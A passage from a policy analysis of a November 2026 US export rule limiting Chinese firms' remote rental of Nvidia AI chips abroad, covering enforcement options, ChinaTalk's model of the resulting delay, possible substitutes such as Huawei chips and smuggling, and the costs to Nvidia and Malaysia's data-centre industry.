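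Before the rule, Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. That was just under the half of a site's computing power at which BIS now says a licence was always necessary. Nvidia's distributors have since adopted a simpler rule, telling buyers that they will not sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. This rule is easy to apply and will remove most rentals to openly Chinese customers. But it also shuts out a Malaysian cloud company that has one small Chinese client, and it does not stop a client who hides being Chinese. The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, nevertheless expects a big shift with "at least half-hearted enforcement".

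**Monitoring power use** is better suited to detecting smuggling than remote access, because a data centre's power draw doesn't show whether its tenants are Malaysian or Chinese. If a site has imported 8,000 H100s, whose servers would need 10 megawatts, but never draws more than 2, it warrants an inspection because the chips may have been moved elsewhere. But idle servers also draw little power, and different chips do very different amounts of work on the same power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points to the lack of physical audits as a further weakness.

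A cloud company's billing records would be far more useful, since they show which chips each customer used and for how long. BIS can demand such records as a condition of a licence, as it did in January 2026 with lists of remote users for H200s, but it has less leverage over a company that does not apply for one.

**Chip location checks** would have a chip answer a coded message from a computer in a known place. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Johor could answer a computer in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26. American lawmakers have proposed requiring a capability like this in exported chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and remotely disabled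 (Fortune, 2025). The checks might show what happened to Megaspeed's missing chips. They cannot police remote access on their own, because a chip rented to a user in China is still at its declared location abroad.

Licence refusals deter operators that want more chips, but not those content to run their H100s until they wear out. Refusals also depend on who decides them. The New York Times has reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales, according to Hindustan Times, while the joint statement on Megaspeed credits him with the investigation's progress. Schneider's *Jensen Returns*, a ChinaTalk podcast with former Biden administration officials Chris McGuire and Peter Harrell, covers laws that would compel BIS to refuse certain licences. Such laws would remove this discretion, so BIS could no longer approve a harmless case or grant a licence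 in exchange for information.

When BIS blacklists a company, the restrictions cover only the names on the list. Inspur's American arm changed its name and kept trading, and SiliconANGLE reported that former executives of another blacklisted company had founded Nettrix, a Chinese server maker that BIS did not list until 2025. BIS listed Megaspeed without the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, McGuire expects the listing to have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases.

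Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever TSMC makes them. On that view, listing Megaspeed replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial and leaves a gap only for weaker chips. Tom's Hardware has the better argument about the most important chips.

Slow enforcement is a more serious problem than Footnote 4. BIS listed Megaspeed about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating it, whereas RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its founding. The 17 people whom federal prosecutors have charged in six chip investigations under the Trump administration were all accused of smuggling, which, unlike remote access, involves a shipment to trace.

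## What closing the channel would change

Supporters of the November 2026 rule, among them the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk's writers, argue that Chinese developers need rented chips for their best models and could not replace them soon. They think the benefits of the resulting delay outweigh its drawbacks. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

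### Who depends on rented chips

Two of China's largest technology companies have said they are short of computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. These statements carry more weight than anonymous ones because both men answer to shareholders, although executives can also use American rules as a convenient excuse for late models.

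The main objection is that the best Chinese developers could manage without renting computing power abroad. Analysts believe that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek reportedly trains in China. DePue's estimates also support the objection, since they imply that final training runs need less than 1 per cent of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company with a stockpile could reserve it for its flagship model and cut back on everything else.

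Moonshot has no such cushion. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same person said the capacity available in China could not make up for losing access overseas. Smaller developers such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) lose money and have to keep releasing models to attract investors. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial-services firm Morningstar, told Hindustan Times that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk".

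The rule may therefore hurt start-ups most, although larger companies probably rent more. That could leave China with fewer serious developers, each better supplied. A Shanghai investor warned that engineers might change jobs or leave the country if they had no chips to work with.

### ChinaTalk's model of the delay

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as a delay in computing power. If Chinese companies would have reached a given level in March without the rule but reach it in June with the rule, the delay is three months. The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad.

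Rented chips make up about a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts. If Chinese companies lost all of them, the remaining two-thirds would have to grow by half to reach the old total. In this simplified calculation, the delay would be 12 months if supply grew by 50 per cent a year, and about seven months if it doubled every year.

ChinaTalk's own result is close to the slower case. Each additional ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops delays China's frontier computing power by a little over a month, as of the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented computing power would delay Chinese developers by five or six months.

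The biggest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in the results. ChinaTalk calls this share the rule's effective reach. It depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much computing power still reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries.

These factors multiply. Suppose the rule covers 95 per cent of rented computing power, BIS licenses a quarter of that, and a third of the rest leaks. The rule then stops about 48 per cent, for a delay of about five months. If BIS instead licensed half under the same rule, and half of the remainder leaked, the rule would stop about 24 per cent, for a delay of about two and a half months.

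According to ChinaTalk, the rule covers nearly all the rented frontier computing power that outsiders can see, so the main doubts concern licences, leaks and the exemption for recommender systems. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said that if BIS reads the exemption broadly, it could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. It notes that a week after BIS issued the rule, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

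ChinaTalk expects the gap in what models can do to be narrower than the gap in computing power, because developers who are behind can copy methods, train on a leading model's answers or benefit from stolen weights. They would still need chips to serve a copied model to millions of users.

### What could replace the rented chips

**Nvidia chips already in Hong Kong** could be the quickest replacement for computing rented abroad. If the reported count of about 600,000 H200s waiting there is right, they would replace about half of the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. The remaining obstacle is the Chinese government, which could let the chips in within weeks, though this would somewhat weaken its policy of favouring domestic chips.

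**Huawei's chips** would take much longer to replace the 1.2 million H100e. That would require about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips at their rated speed, nearly all of Huawei's estimated maximum output for 2026, which other customers are already buying. Memory is a bottleneck. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. SMIC, the state-backed manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, is expanding slowly because it struggles to buy advanced chipmaking tools.

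The bank UBS nevertheless expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That share can rise because foreign supply falls, and if the total supply is small, Chinese developers may still have less computing power than they would have had by renting it abroad.

Huawei's chips must also work reliably through training runs that last for weeks. According to Lin, the consultant Paul Triolo told Voice of America that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether they can. Zhipu and DeepSeek have a head start on Moonshot because they have been adapting their software to Huawei's processors. Moonshot is only now planning to approach Chinese chipmakers about training, according to the Reuters source.

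The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips they design made abroad. It ended a self-certification procedure that had let foreign factories clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung, the Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers, have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. ChinaTalk's model leaves out this restriction, so the rule as a whole could cause a longer delay than the model predicts.

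**Smuggling** had supplied an estimated 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about half of what Chinese companies now rent, and it took several years. Smugglers can still get the newest products, since B300s recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. But their usual route through South-East Asia now requires licences, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations.

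Closing the rental market could also encourage smuggling. An operator in Johor with thousands of chips, a bank loan and no Chinese tenants would have a strong motive to sell the chips to anyone who asked. Chinese buyers would pay well, and the new import controls would not stop the sale because the chips are already in the region.

**Renting in the United States** needs no new factories and, as the rule stands, no licence. Moonshot could sign a contract in Virginia as quickly as in Johor if it found a willing provider with free chips. ChinaTalk expects American data-centre capacity to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad need only about 1 gigawatt. But little of the American capacity is free. Son In-jun, a researcher at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, told Korea JoongAng Daily that North American cloud companies are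 themselves short of computing power. Washington could also end the option quickly, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to address it. A developer could lose access partway through a six-month training run in Virginia if BIS changed the rule or the provider withdrew.

Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in other countries, such as Japan or Kazakhstan. But the remote-access control applies there too, so a middleman would have to hide the client or keep each site below the threshold.

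Distillation lets a developer get more from few chips, but it is becoming harder. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation of its Claude models by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, Moonshot has begun to use Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a Reuters report relayed in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

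Distillation cannot replace rented chips because it helps with a different stage of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Voice of America that losing access to American models would soon affect post-training, when a developer refines an already trained model. Losing rented chips would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. A developer with plenty of copied answers would still need a strong model to train on them.

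Together, these substitutes could probably replace a good part of the rented computing power by the end of 2028. They probably could not do so in 2027 unless Beijing lets the H200s in or Chinese developers find room in American data centres. The second step of the supporters' argument therefore holds for about a year and then weakens.

### What a delay is worth

American officials and companies that want strict controls often cite recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, attributes this argument to Anthropic and many China hawks. If models could soon build their successors without human help, the leader might gain a lasting advantage within months, and a six-month delay at the right moment could decide the contest. Anthropic also wants the leading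 developers to slow down for safety. On this argument, the United States can risk that only if China slows down too.

Jensen Huang and his allies think that self-improvement is an ordinary step in AI development. If they are right, China would fall behind by six months once and then catch up as its chip industry grew, while American companies would have given up sales for a temporary gain. The dispute is partly about how AI will develop, so chip statistics cannot settle it. The military case for the rule depends less on this question, but a delay matters less to an army that can copy any finished model its country already has.

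Chinese models have recently been about six months behind American ones, according to Hindustan Times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. If the increase is only about three months, the rule's supporters are accepting its drawbacks for a fairly small change in the models themselves, and some of that change would come from the crackdown on distillation.

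### Whether the controls help Huawei

Nvidia and others argue that cutting Chinese developers off from American chips will help China build its own. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, thanked President Trump in an interview with The Times and said that overtaking the United States was only a "matter of time". It also quotes David Shin, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, who expects the controls to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency by giving it a motive.

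There is already some sign of this. Tencent and similar companies plan to spend significantly more on domestic chips in 2027, and Wu says Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Huawei cannot meet existing demand, so new customers will not increase its output much next year. The extra revenue could pay for more factories and engineers, so any help to Huawei would probably take years to show.

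The table shows Rhodium Group's estimates of the computing power installed in the United States, as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use, under two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it strictly enforces limits on rental and smuggling, and stops licensing H200s for China.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
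|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In each column for 2030, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But this assumes that the policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chipmakers grow, which Nvidia disputes. If strict controls turned slow growth into quick growth, the largest effect that Rhodium's two growth paths allow, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027. For Nvidia's argument to hold, strict controls would have to speed up Chinese chipmakers' growth by more than that, or continue to do so well after 2030.

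Rhodium's strict policy includes much more than the November rule, so the difference in the table is not the effect of that rule alone. A ratio is also a poor measure of whether Chinese developers have enough chips for a particular purpose.

Huang also argues that continued access keeps China dependent on American technology, which gives Washington leverage. But that leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to cut off access at some point. A supporter of the rule can reply that Washington should do so now, before Huawei has a substitute. Anyone who prefers to wait would have to name a better time, and the threat weakens every year as Chinese output grows.

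Beijing's refusal of H200s had already weakened the argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and ChinaTalk suggests that Xi Jinping might not mind the rule. Renting abroad let developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software while Beijing was trying to get them to stop using both. Closing the channel reduces China's computing power, but it also removes a competitor to the domestic chips that Beijing wants developers to buy, so Beijing's interests differ from Moonshot's.

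### What it costs Nvidia and the host countries

Nvidia can probably absorb the loss for now. It forecasts $130 billion in revenue for its current quarter without counting any data-centre sales to China, and Son expects North American customers to take much of the supply that China cannot buy. But the forecast doesn't show how much Nvidia would lose, because a chip that a Malaysian company buys and rents to ByteDance does not count as a sale to China.

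The loss will be harder to absorb in Malaysia. The country approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2 per cent of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Malaysia's trade ministry has said the country will not let anyone use it to get round export controls. A Malaysian operator whose customers are mainly Chinese has to find new customers, get a licence or stop expanding.

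Malaysian builders are better protected. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports record contracts this year worth RM18.2 billion ($4.4 billion). Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank say the builders they follow work mostly for American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The analysts expect future demand to favour American customers and operators without Chinese links. Malaysia's data-centre boom may therefore continue while Malaysian companies' share of it shrinks.

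Lenders could also lose money. The law firm Dechert points out in *New AI Export Controls* (2026) that a licence refusal can reduce both a borrower's income and the value of the servers that secure the loan. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that lent against H100s expected to rent them to another customer if the borrower failed. If that customer is Chinese, the new operator may need a licence.

Some of the opposition is about precedent. Writing about the Remote Access Security Act in May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described industry groups and foreign governments as wary of giving Washington sweeping powers over a cross-border service. A government that accepts American limits on Chinese tenants might worry that Washington will later object to other tenants.

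### Renting under licence

Washington could also let Chinese companies keep renting, provided they accept monitoring. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for cloud providers to check who uses their machines and report it to the federal government. It says both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such a system. Rhodium's first scenario goes further by sending Chinese customers to large American cloud companies, which American officials can question directly.

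The appeal of this approach is that Washington would know who was using the chips and could cut them off. An outright ban gives it neither that knowledge nor that control, since the customer may move to a smuggler or a middleman who keeps false records or none. The January 2026 licences for H200s offer a precedent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporters had to certify that nobody would use the chips for military or intelligence work or transfer model weights.

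However, cutting off access does little once the customer has trained the model and taken its weights home. Monitoring would show American officials that Moonshot was training K4, but Moonshot would still get the model unless the officials stopped the run. Rhodium's figures for 2030 reflect this, with a smaller American lead under licensed renting than under strict controls.

Under this arrangement, BIS could license a Chinese company to serve Indonesian shoppers from Johor but refuse to license large training runs. The provider would need to check that the customer did not start training models at night, which it could partly do from the pattern of traffic between chips.

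BIS could adopt this middle course without changing the rule, since it has promised to judge each application separately. According to ChinaTalk, it has not said what factors it will consider, so it could use the same rule to impose a near-total ban or to allow monitored renting. Rhodium Group argues that under either policy Washington first has to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, because a company that can rent secretly has no reason to accept conditions. The firm thinks the most likely outcome is that Washington follows neither course consistently, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in influence at the White House.

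### The first weeks

Chinese companies began reacting before BIS issued the rule. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that they were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), one major cloud provider had discussed the idea internally, some companies had approached data-centre operators, and smaller developers were considering the same. Some of the "rush" in the headlines was therefore still discussion, and nobody has reported how much capacity any company reserved.

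Suppliers changed their behaviour faster. Nvidia first capped its cloud partners' new Chinese business at 49 per cent. Within weeks, its distributors were reportedly refusing to supply anyone with Chinese tenants, which is stricter than the rule itself. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next order has to go along with this.

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, which cited The Information. At $70,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 2,100 Blackwell chips or rent several times as many for a year. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer losing capacity, although Moonshot had not yet used it.

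The property consultant Samuel Tan told The Straits Times that investors in Johor had become more selective but had not left. Ahmed, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, that the region had excess data-centre capacity. Some of the empty space therefore probably results from earlier overbuilding, or from tenants who held back because they expected the rule.

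The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence of the rule's effect than many headlines suggested. Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights), in November. Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule, and one source partly blamed better defences against distillation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly have caused that delay. The same source forecast that the rule could delay the release further, into early 2027 or later. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

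Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put K4 around the middle of 2027. It still has some of that computing power and is looking for more in Europe.

None of these reports measures how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year, but the first news of its decisions may come from the companies. Trade figures will also take time to show an effect because, as Dechert notes, chips already on their way on 19 November can still arrive under the old rules until 21 December. January's import figures will be the first without them.
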